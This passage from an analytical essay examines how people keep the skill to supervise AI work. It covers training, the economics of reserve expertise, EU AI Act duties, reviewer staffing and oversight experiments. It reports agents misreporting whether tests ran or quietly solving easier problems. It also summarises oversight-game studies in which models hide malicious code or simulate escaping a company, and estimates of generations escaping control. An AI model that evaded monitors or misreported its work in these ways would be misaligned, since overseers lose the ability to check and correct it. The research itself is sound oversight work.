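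Under the proposal, a resident who submits an AI-written discharge summary without reading it has misclassified the task, because she handed over work that needed her expertise. A teacher can point out that specific mistake more easily than a general habit of relying on AI.

The scheme depends on learners knowing what they can and can't do, but Tsim and colleagues' own evidence suggests that they don't. In a study of 157 first-year medical students who examined virtual patients, between 95 and 98 percent overestimated how well they had done. In other experiments, as people relied more on AI, they caught fewer of its errors but remained just as confident. A student who wrongly thinks she can check a diagnosis will put that task in the wrong category without realizing it. It would be safer for a teacher to sort the tasks, based on how the student does on tests without AI, until the student's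 own estimates prove accurate.

In the "substitute" category, the learner by definition can't check what the AI produces, so somebody else has to. A hospital that put many tasks in this category would need additional senior doctors to review the AI's output.

Tsim and colleagues present a proposal with testable predictions but do not report a trial of it. Experiments have shown more clearly how easily AI misleads learners. In one, medical students who read misleading AI explanations diagnosed patients less accurately than students who had no explanations, and their confidence no longer reflected whether they were right. Telling people that AI makes mistakes is unlikely to be enough, since training did not prevent automation bias in the experiments that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

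A trial could settle much of this at modest cost. Researchers could randomly assign junior auditors to attend a lecture on AI's weaknesses, to spend a few months looking for planted errors and getting feedback, or to do the same audits by hand. Six months later, all the auditors would check a new model's work, which would contain known faults. Some would do this without an automated checker. Researchers would need to count false alarms as well as misses, because an auditor who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan propose a similar but longer study that would link records of the work people do to repeated tests of what they can detect.

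### How much would carry over to AI

Reactor operators can train for rare events because engineers know most of the ways a reactor can fail and have built simulators that reproduce them. Nobody has a comparable list of failures for AI agents. The training also has to match the machine, and a reactor operator's licence is valid for only one facility. This works because reactors change slowly, but AI systems change so much faster that supervisors would be working with a very different system by the end of a two-year training cycle.

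The gap is narrower than this suggests, because many of the mistakes AI systems make are old ones. A contract that leaves out a termination clause is faulty whether a person or a machine drafted it, and law firms have long known what such faults look like. Professions could already teach people to spot these mistakes using planted errors and simulated cases. A set of accounts that depreciates a van over the wrong number of years would make a good exercise, and would remain useful after the next AI model is released.

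It is harder to train people to catch failures that come from the way an agent works. An agent might report that it had run a test when it hadn't, or solve an easier problem than the one it was given and describe the result convincingly. People have less experience of these failures, and the next model may fail differently. But supervisors of AI have one advantage over pilots, because a company can store a complete record of what an agent did. It could replay last month's work to trainees, including the mistakes that took weeks to discover, and ask them to find where things went wrong. This would cost far less than a flight simulator. It would also keep the exercises up to date, much as reactor operators' lectures have to concentrate on subjects where their plant's experience has shown a weakness.

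Such a library would contain only failures that somebody had noticed. Aviation has met a similar problem. A 2013 study for NASA, cited in the 2016 audit, found that responses pilots had practised in predictable training sessions might not carry over to real surprises. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) warns that familiar, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's true skill, and recommends adding unexpected ones, such as a hand-flown approach from 20 miles out without the usual guidance. Pilots can improvise in that situation because they understand how an aircraft flies. A supervisor facing an unfamiliar AI failure would likewise have to rely on a deep knowledge of the subject, which supports Rayo's case for general principles. That knowledge is also the part of expertise that short drills are least likely to provide.

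Simulation also seems to work better as a supplement to real practice than as a complete replacement. The nurses who did well still spent half of their clinical hours with patients, and pilots and reactor operators work with real aircraft and plants between exercises. If AI took over nearly all of a junior lawyer's drafting, she would get much less real practice than any of them. A firm could avoid this by reserving some real cases for trainees to handle without AI, though those cases would take longer.

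No one yet licenses supervisors of AI the way regulators license reactor operators. The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But as Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how those people are to stay competent when AI does the routine work. Course hours would not show whether they had stayed competent, so a regulator could instead ask for the results of regular tests without AI, as the nuclear rules do. The tests could include one kind of fault that was left out of the training. Supervisors who found the practised faults but missed the new one would have learned to recognise particular faults, but not to check AI's work more generally.

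## Who pays to keep skills that are rarely used

Practice and testing cost money every year, while the failures they prepare people for may be years apart. Regulators make nuclear plants and airlines pay for this, but most employers decide for themselves. Economists give two reasons to expect these employers to maintain too little skill: good automated checks make human skill less valuable most of the time, and trained staff can leave for a competitor.

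### Better checkers, weaker reserves

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose reviewers look for one kind of error with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. Evidence from different sources adds up. Anyone can supply a little, trained reviewers supply more, and the checker supplies the rest while it works. On a common scale:

evidence = 0.25 + human skill + checker

detection rate = Φ(√evidence − 1.645)

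Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below x, and 1.645 is the cutoff at which reviewers wrongly reject 5 percent of sound work. With skill at 2.46 and no checker, the evidence is 2.71. Its square root equals the cutoff of 1.645, so reviewers catch Φ(0), or half, of the errors. Adding a checker worth 6.25 raises that share to 91 percent.

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. Each organisation weighs the cost of practice and training against the harm from missed errors, bears all of that harm itself, and foresees that unused skill will fade. The table shows the state of each organisation after its checker has worked for a long time, and what happens when the checker then fails.

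| Checker | Human skill kept | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These numbers come from a simulation. In it, the organisation with the best checker has given up routine practice altogether. When the checker fails, its reviewers catch only slightly more errors than people with no special training, who would catch 12.6 percent.

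The formula shows why it lets this happen. If an organisation raised its skill from the lowest level in the table to the highest, it would catch 87 percent of errors instead of 53 with the weakest checker working, and 99.9 percent instead of 99.3 with the best. When the checker fails, the extra skill catches just as many additional errors in either case, but in the simulation that happens only about a fifth of the time. Averaged over the times when the checker works and when it fails, the extra skill catches about 38 more errors in every 100 with the weakest checker and about 11 more with the best.

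So no organisation in the model is being careless. Over the long run, the one with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During interruptions, the one with the best checker misses more, 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. If every error does the same harm, the best checker is still the better choice. That choice looks worse if many hospitals buy the same checker and all lose it on the same day.

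### Why retraining comes too late

The organisations in the simulation start rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails, and new training takes effect after one period. Most training takes longer, and retraining begun after the failure cannot help with decisions made during the delay. In Gan and Gan's example of a four-period delay and a 10 percent loss of skill each period, an organisation had to start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill it needed.

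Longer training requires a larger reserve. With a delay of eight periods, the organisation would need about 2.1 times the requirement (1/0.9⁷), and eight years is not long for training a specialist doctor from scratch. The organisation can hold a smaller reserve if trainees are already on their way, if checking by hand during the interruption keeps people in practice, or if the checker comes back sooner.

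Average uptime does not show whether the reserve is big enough. Two checkers can be out of service for the same total time, even if one fails often for an hour and the other rarely but for months. Gan and Gan find that interruptions that tend to last make a first unit of skill worth less while the checker works and much more once it has failed. An organisation then has the strongest reason to train people after the failure, when it is too late to help with the first decisions.

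Better checkers do not always weaken the reserve. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for example by producing evidence that only an expert can interpret. In the model, a better checker always reduces the value of skill if reviewers are allowed to wrongly reject more than about 2.3 percent of sound work. Under a stricter limit, it can increase the value of skill, but only where people and the checker together catch fewer than half of the errors. The formula also does not hold if people and the checker tend to miss the same errors, because their evidence can then no longer simply be added together. And if skill barely fades, or cheap training maintains it, the organisation may lose little by relying on the checker. The arithmetic of the reserve needs fewer assumptions, only that skill fades and training takes time.

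### Skills that rivals can hire

Becker argued in 1962 that workers have to pay for general training themselves, by accepting low wages while they learn, because any employer will later pay them the full value of the skill. A firm would share the cost with its workers only if the skill were useful in that firm alone. A bank can therefore profit from teaching an analyst to use its own software, but has less reason to teach her to find errors in any company's accounts. The same applies to maintaining portable skills, because an employer that keeps its staff in practice also makes them more attractive to competitors.

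Juniors used to repay firms for their training by doing routine work, which made it less of a problem if competitors later poached them. Garicano argues in Silicon Continent that AI makes poaching a bigger worry by removing that repayment. Similarly, if a software company has its senior engineers work one day a week without AI, it loses some output every week, and it loses the benefit of that practice for any engineer who leaves.

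*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI is better than its workers at a task but sometimes fails. The firm chooses how much to involve workers in the task. Involving them lowers output now but builds the skill they will need when the AI fails. If workers can't leave, the firm invests most in the least skilled, who have the most to learn and are the cheapest to bring up to a useful level. It invests less as the AI becomes more reliable, because it will need the workers' skills less often.

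A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to keep. With the learning and forgetting rates from one of Singh and colleagues' examples, if the AI fails 45 percent of the time, a worker must take part in 57 percent of the work to avoid getting worse. If it fails 5 percent of the time, she must take part in 92 percent.

Singh and colleagues then let workers choose between two identical firms that pay the same wages. If workers care little about what a job will teach them, both firms tend to invest less than a firm whose workers can't leave, much as Becker would have predicted. If workers care a lot, a firm can attract them by offering practice. But it will mostly offer practice to people who are already nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future pay the most. Competition for staff might therefore keep experts in practice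 but do little for beginners.

A firm can also earn more by letting its rival train workers. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the firm that trains earns 7.465 per worker, while the one that doesn't earns 7.732, or 3.6 percent more, because it later hires some of the people its rival trained. The AI in this example fails 72 percent of the time at first and 48 percent later, so the example shows that free-riding can be profitable but is weak evidence of how profitable it would be with today's systems.

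### Public money

American taxpayers already pay for much of doctors' training. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Graduate Medical Education, 2025* estimates that in fiscal year 2023 Medicare paid hospitals $6.1 billion for the direct costs of 116,431 trainees, such as their stipends and their supervisors' salaries. That is about $52,000 per trainee. Medicare also pays towards the higher cost of care in teaching hospitals, where trainees may order extra tests as part of their training. Together, these payments came to an estimated $21.2 billion, or roughly $180,000 per trainee.

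Medicare generally does not base its payments on what it costs to train a doctor, so neither figure measures that cost. The armed forces' residencies cost an estimated $199,000 to $387,000 per trainee in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Support for Graduate Medical Education*. Training places for 50,000 junior lawyers, auditors and engineers would cost $9 billion a year at $180,000 each. The total might be lower in professions that have no patients to treat, or higher if juniors produced nothing a firm could sell.

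Funding rules can also remain in place after they are out of date. Mansell and Schwartzman (2026) complain in *More doctors where they're needed* that Medicare's formula is nearly forty years old and keeps residency places far from where patients most need doctors. A fund for AI supervisors that fixed the number of places in each profession could go out of date much faster.

Medicare's payments also stop when the residency ends, so they help people acquire a skill but not keep it. A government that wanted experienced radiologists to keep up their ability to read scans without AI would have to pay for that separately, perhaps by funding a set number of unaided readings each year.

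### Levies on employers

The Brookings op-ed that proposes a training fund cites Britain's apprenticeship levy as a precedent. Large employers pay the levy and can reclaim the money only by spending it on approved training. It began in 2017 and applies to firms with annual pay bills above £3 million (Stein, *IFS calls for uniform subsidy rate for apprenticeship levy*). The levy raised £4.1 billion in 2024–25, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Apprenticeship Levy* (2026).

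The levy has been better at raising money than at helping beginners. Chowen (2026), in *Apprenticeships for under-19s still sinking*, reports that people under 19 started 23.8 percent of new apprenticeships between August 2025 and January 2026, down from about 28 percent in earlier years, while people over 25 started half. Employers had rushed to enrol staff on higher-level courses before the government withdrew funding for them, but the number of under-19 starts fell even without counting that rush. The levy also didn't lead to a general rise in training. Tahir, in *Behind the numbers*, found that employers' spending per trainee had fallen by 27 percent since 2011.

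Stein reports that the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research organisation, has warned about plans to let the levy fund other kinds of training, because much of the money could go on courses that firms would have bought anyway. The government has since tried to direct more levy money to young people, and now pays the full cost of apprenticeships for eligible under-25s at smaller firms, according to the Department for Education's *Budget 2025*. Under rules in force since August 2026, large employers' new levy funds expire after 12 months instead of 24, and an employer that has used up its funds pays 25 percent of further training costs instead of 5.

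For AI supervision, money spent on older staff need not be wasted, since they have skills to maintain. The bigger problem is that the levy is based on payroll, so a firm that replaced half its staff with AI would pay less, while one that kept its juniors would pay as much as before. Brookings' version avoids this by charging firms that automate entry-level jobs, but officials would then have to identify jobs that firms never advertised.

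### Contracts between firms and workers

Under a pay-back contract, an employee who leaves within, say, three years of a training course repays part of its cost. If a competitor wants to hire her sooner, it can make the repayment for her, and the firm that trained her gets its money back. This addresses Becker's problem without public money.

Tying workers to a firm in return for training works best for a course with a price and an end date. It is hard to put a price on five years of drafting one contract a week without AI, and a firm could overcharge beginners who can't yet tell that their training is poor. Tying workers down could also reduce the practice they get. Singh and colleagues' model suggests that if workers choose jobs for what they will learn, firms offer practice because workers are free to leave. Garicano suggests that competitors could instead share the cost of training through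 an industry-wide consortium, so a firm that hired someone from a rival would already have paid towards that person's training.

None of this would change the result in Gan and Gan's simulation, where the organisation with the best checker still lets its skill decline even though rivals never hire away each other's staff.

### Liability and minimum standards

An organisation has less reason to prevent errors when someone else suffers from them. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation that has the intermediate checker and bears only 30 percent of the harm keeps a skill level of 0.57 instead of 2.46. When the checker first fails, the organisation catches 23 percent of errors instead of 50. In theory, making it liable for all the harm would remove that difference. Gan and Gan also cite a model by Bauer in which liability, together with preserved skill, lets a firm show its competence to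 clients who can't judge its work.

For liability to work, courts would have to trace each harm to a missed error and collect from a firm that could still pay. Even perfect liability would give firms a reason to reduce expected harm but would not guarantee any particular performance on a bad day, since the organisation that catches only 21.5 percent of errors already bears the full harm.

A regulator could preserve rarely used skills by setting a minimum detection standard, which would require every organisation to be able to catch at least half of a named kind of error whenever its checker fails. In the simulation, the standard adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations already keep enough skill. With the best checker, it adds 0.106 to a cost of 0.701 per period, or about 15 percent. The savings from the better checker would more than cover this, since the total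 of 0.807 is still well below the 1.203 that the organisation with the intermediate checker pays. The regulator would not need to know how often checkers fail, which is hard to estimate when failures are rare.

The standard would have to limit false alarms too. If reviewers who normally use the best checker are allowed to reject 20 percent of sound work during an interruption, instead of 5 percent, they catch 50.6 percent of errors without any extra skill. Allowing more false alarms could be a sensible emergency measure where delays do little harm. An organisation that can safely stop work until the checker returns may not need a reserve, but an emergency department can't close for a week.

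Measuring compliance takes many test cases. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases can distinguish reviewers who catch half the errors from those who catch 90 percent. The same test can't reliably detect the first group's loss of skill over a single period. A regulator would need larger tests, or results pooled across many reviewers, to notice a decline early.

### What European law requires

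This summer, lawmakers weakened one of the three articles in the European Union's AI Act on what people who work with AI should know or be able to do. Article 4 used to require companies that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires them only to take measures to support AI literacy, not to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. Lawmakers said that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones in particular.

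Even the old duty had little to do with finding errors. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the Act's definition, which covers the knowledge needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks. A hospital could teach all its staff this without teaching anyone to spot a bleed on a scan.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The supplier must enable those people to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

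The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to competent people and give them the support they need. The Omnibus did not change this wording, but it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

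Duties may be weaker for some products. The Commission can limit Article 14 where product law already protects people equally well. The Omnibus also moves machinery out of the Act's main rules and has the Commission add matching requirements to machinery law. These include the requirements of Article 14 but not those of Article 26, so factories may not have the same duty to appoint competent overseers.

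None of the three articles specifies how people should stay competent, which errors they must be able to find, or how often anyone should test them. Suppose a hospital appoints competent radiologists in August 2028 and they read every scan with AI for the next five years. Article 26 will still require them to be competent, but the hospital will have no prescribed way to check whether they are. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request European standards to help organisations meet their duties for high-risk systems. Such a standard could prescribe a regular test without AI and a minimum detection rate.

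## Whether people can check so much work from stronger systems

Even well-trained supervisors may be too few to check all the work AI produces, or not skilled enough to judge it. An employer willing to pay can address the shortage by hiring more of them. It is less clear what helps when the AI is better at the work than the person checking it.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose an insurer's AI agents settle 10,000 claims a day, and a person needs 15 minutes to check one. Checking them all takes 2,500 hours. If each reviewer can check carefully for six hours a day, the insurer needs about 417 reviewers. If it checks a random 5 percent of the claims, it needs about 21.

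Whether 21 reviewers are enough depends on the kind of error. If they look at 5 percent of claims and notice half of the faults in those, they have a 2.5 percent chance of catching a one-off mistake in a single claim. If the AI misreads a rule and makes the same mistake in 50 claims that day, the chance that they notice it at least once is 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or about 72 percent.

| Reviewers | Share of claims checked | Chance of noticing a fault repeated in 50 claims | Chance of noticing a fault in one claim |
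|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 5% | 72% | 2.5% |
| 42 | 10% | 92% | 5% |
| 105 | 25% | 99.9% | 12.5% |
| 417 | 100% | almost 100% | 50% |

Training reviewers better can help about as much as hiring more of them. If the 21 reviewers noticed 90 percent of the faults in the work they checked, instead of half, they would find the repeated fault 90 percent of the time, almost as often as 42 reviewers who notice half.

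If the number of claims grew tenfold and the AI made the repeated mistake at the same rate, the original 21 reviewers would still find it about 71 percent of the time, because they would still check 500 claims a day and the same proportion of those would contain the mistake. But their chance of catching a one-off mistake would fall to 0.25 percent. A fairly small staff can therefore watch for systematic faults in a very large amount of work, but it will miss nearly all isolated ones.

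The insurer could do better by choosing which claims to check. If a screening tool put 80 percent of the faulty claims among the 5 percent that people review, the 21 reviewers would catch a one-off mistake 40 percent of the time. They would then depend on the tool to identify suspicious claims.

These figures also assume that when one reviewer misses a fault, the next may still see it. Suppose instead that either everyone on the staff or no one knows how to recognise the fault, with equal probability. The 21 reviewers would then find the repeated fault about 46 percent of the time, and all 417 would find it only 50 percent of the time. Hiring more people with the same training doesn't help if that training never taught them to recognise the fault.

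### Signs of strain

Scientific publishing already has more work than its senior checkers can easily handle. Submissions have outgrown the number of area chairs at ICLR and at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, where Gan and Gan report a rise from 11.2 to 13.0 submissions per area chair in a year. The number of ordinary reviewers grew faster than submissions at both conferences, helped at ICLR by a new reciprocal-reviewing rule that did not cover area chairs. These counts don't show how much time anyone spent on a paper, or how much of the growth in submissions was due to AI.

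The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, responded by limiting each submitter to two papers a month from 1 October 2026. It called the limit a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more thin papers. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose to 42,152 in October, a record at the time. A cap per person does little to limit the total when the number of people submitting also grows.

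In software, people are still involved in most of the work but may be reading less of it. AI now generates 75 percent of new code at Google, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and human developers review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). That figure doesn't show how carefully people examined the code, since a person can steer an agent with a single instruction.

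Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, looked for signs of attention in the public code of AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes and others comment on them. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. Another person still formally reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But human comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of their earlier level for those changes, and to 36 percent for changes with signs of AI use.

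Reviewers may not have been working any less. If output nearly tripled while comments per line roughly halved, the total number of comments rose by something like 30 percent. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different sets of changes, but it suggests that reviewers wrote more comments and spread them over far more code. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code had improved. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat the decline as a reason to investigate, not as proof that reviewers understand less.

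Some researchers inside AI companies are more direct. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### Checking less, but choosing what to check

Few people who have studied the problem expect humans to approve everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is impossible for people to approve each action as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, and that they review actions in batches and get help from AI. An agent that proves reliable would need fewer approvals. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) similarly proposes focusing human effort on decisions, which are rare, and leaving mechanical checks of the many individual changes to machines.

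This could greatly reduce the work of checking. If the insurer's 10,000 daily claims followed from 20 new decisions about how to apply its rules, and a person needed six hours to examine each decision properly, 20 people could examine all the decisions in a day. This would catch a misread rule before the AI had applied it to anyone. The insurer would still need to check a sample of the results to catch claims in which the AI applied the right rule to the wrong customer.

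Bodkin and colleagues propose checking the people as well. In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of AI research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question the staff responsible for it for perhaps 90 minutes. The staff can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must explain thoroughly how the work is designed, what the software does and why they made their choices. They don't have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since researchers in general can't yet do that. If the staff can't explain something important, the company has to stop releasing anything that depends on the work until they can.

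Sampling works well here because the audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding. If staff could not explain a quarter of the company's projects, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one such project. If the share were 5 percent, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. These numbers hold only if auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they recognised it half the time, the company would need 35 audits instead of 17.

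No company has tried this yet. It would also increase the demand for supervisors, because the auditors would need to know the subject as well as the staff do. But it would give employers a reason to keep their staff capable, and it would test understanding more directly than a signature on a code review.

### Judging work that one could not do

A reviewer with plenty of time may still be unable to tell whether an answer is right. Researchers in scalable oversight study whether AI can help such a reviewer, but they can't tell whether a method worked if nobody knows the right answer.

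In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a way around this called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed. The researchers choose a task on which the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, as everyone would have to if AI surpassed the experts. At the end, the researchers compare the results with what experts know.

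In one test, people answered multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. They averaged 57 percent alone and 75 percent when they could question the model in a chat. The model's best score by itself was 66 percent. In the second test, people had five minutes to answer a question about a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. They scored 49 percent alone and 77 percent with the model, which scored 67 percent by itself.

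This was encouraging, but each average came from only four people. The researchers told them the right answer after every question, and a supervisor of more capable AI would not have those answers. People also became overconfident with the model's help. The group was still wrong on 19 percent of the exam questions where its combined confidence was highest.

The study also gives some idea of how much expertise helps. No experts took the test, but a published estimate is that a group of them would score about 90 percent on the exam questions, 33 percentage points above the unaided participants. The model's help closed 18 points of that gap. The researchers left a fifth participant out of the averages for knowing too much. Working alone, this person scored 84 percent, which was higher than the average of the other four with AI.

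### Later experiments with human judges

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the exam results and found that people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that some of the gain came from people relying on their own answer when they knew the subject and otherwise accepting the model's. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it will work less well as models improve.

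Recchia and colleagues tested judgement without that advantage by giving 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly three of each person's four. Participants were right 55 percent of the time before they consulted the model and 71 percent afterwards. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting all the model's answers.

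The results can also be read as a test of supervision. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong (about 38 percent), and the wrong answer in about 18 percent of the cases where it was right. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, participants made more mistaken corrections than good ones. A supervisor like this could still be useful where an undetected error does far more harm than a false alarm, but would make an ordinary claims department less accurate.

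Some of the good corrections took skill. In 40 of the 72 cases, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or did both. Another 20 depended more on luck, because the model gave them the right answer this time.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

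In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers over several rounds, and a judge decides between them. Each copy is meant to expose the other's false claims, so that the judge only has to follow the argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people who had no expertise in the scientific and technological developments discussed, such as mirror life. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

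After reading a debate, the judges chose the right answer 57.6 percent of the time, up from 41.3 percent. After talking to a single AI adviser, which might argue for either answer, their accuracy was about 50 percent. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right half the time, so debate helped people recover from mistaken beliefs but did not make them reliable. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3 percent. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

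Judges' confidence was a useful but imperfect guide to whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of judges were that confident. An organisation could reduce the number of experts it needs by acting on confident verdicts and sending only the rest to an expert, but at that rate a quarter of the confident verdicts would be wrong.

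None of these experiments had experts and lay people judge the same arguments, so they can't show how much a better-educated judge would gain from debate. The best evidence comes from Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues describe. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If this holds for supervision, training is most valuable where it keeps people better than the AI at an important part of the task, even a small one.

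Experts also have to act on the errors they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who rated teaching videos saw an AI judge's assessments, some of which contained planted errors. Given one assessment with a planted error and one correct assessment, they agreed less with the flawed one 77 percent of the time. Yet they revised only 21 percent of the ratings affected by errors, hardly more than the 17 percent when the AI was correct. An employer that measured only whether its experts could recognise a bad assessment would overestimate how much they protected its customers.

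### When the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees widens. They had AI models play four games in which one side tried to evade the other's oversight. In the first, one model hid malicious behaviour in a program and another inspected the code. In the second, a model secretly playing a "Mafia" member tried to keep five others from identifying it. The third was a debate, with the judge as the overseer, and the fourth was a simulation in which an AI tried to escape from a company.

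Engels and colleagues measured general ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win about 91 percent of the time. A model's general rating doesn't directly measure its skill at catching another model, so they also estimated how much each side's skill at each game rose with general ability.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which then checked a still stronger one, up to the strongest model. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, using the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for malicious code and 9.4 percent for the escape simulation. The rate for debate was 51.7 percent, but a judge who guessed would be right 50 percent of the time. Success rates generally fell further as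 the gap grew.

Such a chain works only if every step works. Three steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time all succeed only 73 percent of the time. The same applies to repeated tests of new models. If each generation had a 5 percent chance of escaping control for good, the chance that people were still in control would fall to half after 13 or 14 generations. With a new generation every three months, that would take less than three and a half years.

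These percentages shouldn't be applied to human supervisors. All the players were AI models acting out roles, and Engels and colleagues say the malicious code was often obvious to people. Stronger models also did better at that game mainly because more of their malicious programs worked. Among the programs that worked, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape notice.

The differences between the games may be more useful than the percentages. In debates, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. With malicious code, general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. An organisation can therefore improve its chances of checking stronger systems by arranging the work so that extra skill benefits the checker. Which arrangement works best can depend on who the checker is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable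 Oversight* (2026) had AI advisers settle their differences step by step instead of debating. This raised the weakest AI judges' accuracy by 6.3 percent on average but slightly lowered that of stronger ones.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

In mathematics, people can already rely on work they could not have produced, because a computer can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it. If the proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a small program can confirm that each step follows from the rules. Once checked this way, a thousand-page proof by an AI needs no more trust than a one-page proof by a student.

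A recent example concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made up of a list of conditions, each involving three statements that may be true or false. The task is to determine whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. With 100 statements there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible choices, or about a million trillion trillion. Computer scientists had faster methods than trying them all, but for decades most believed that the time required must still grow exponentially with the number of statements. This belief, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, holds that for some number c above zero, no method can always solve a puzzle with n statements in about 2^(cn) steps.

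On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis that its AI had found, The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The refutation came with a proof checked in Lean, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). A Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

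The Lean proof spared experts the slow search for a hidden mistake in the argument, but they still had to make sure that the theorem Lean had checked would refute the hypothesis. To do that, it must show that for every c above zero, however small, some method needs no more than about 2^(cn) steps. Lean would also accept a proof for a single value, such as c = 0.9, but computer scientists already know that result. Someone who understands the hypothesis has to check that the theorem covers every c, that the formal definitions of a puzzle and a computing step match the usual ones, and that the author has not added an assumption or left a gap, both of which Lean allows.

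This takes much less work than reading the whole proof, since the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter, but it still takes an expert. People also have to decide which of the many computer science results that assumed the hypothesis can be proved another way, and whether the new method is useful in practice, because a method can be faster for enormous puzzles and slower for every puzzle anyone wants to solve. Lean can't help with either judgment. The simpler proofs may help, since they give people a better chance of understanding why the result is true.

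Most work that needs supervision has no such proof. Programmers can prove that some software meets a formal specification, but someone still has to check that the specification describes what its users need. If nobody had specified that the finance team in the first section must be able to rerun old invoices at the start of each month, the team would still have a problem. Nobody can formally prove that a contract is fair or that a shadow on a scan is harmless. Where proof is possible, though, far fewer people are needed, and they should learn to state exactly what they want rather than to follow long arguments.

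### Checkers with the same blind spots

An employer without proofs or enough people to check AI work will be tempted to have one AI check another. Catalini and colleagues object that models tend to share blind spots. Suppose an AI system makes 100 serious mistakes and a checker misses 10 of them. If a second checker also misses 10 percent, independently of the first, about one mistake gets past both. If it still misses 10 percent overall, but those include half of the mistakes the first checker missed, five get past both. The second checker would look equally good in both cases when tested alone, so the employer would not know that it was getting much less protection than it expected.

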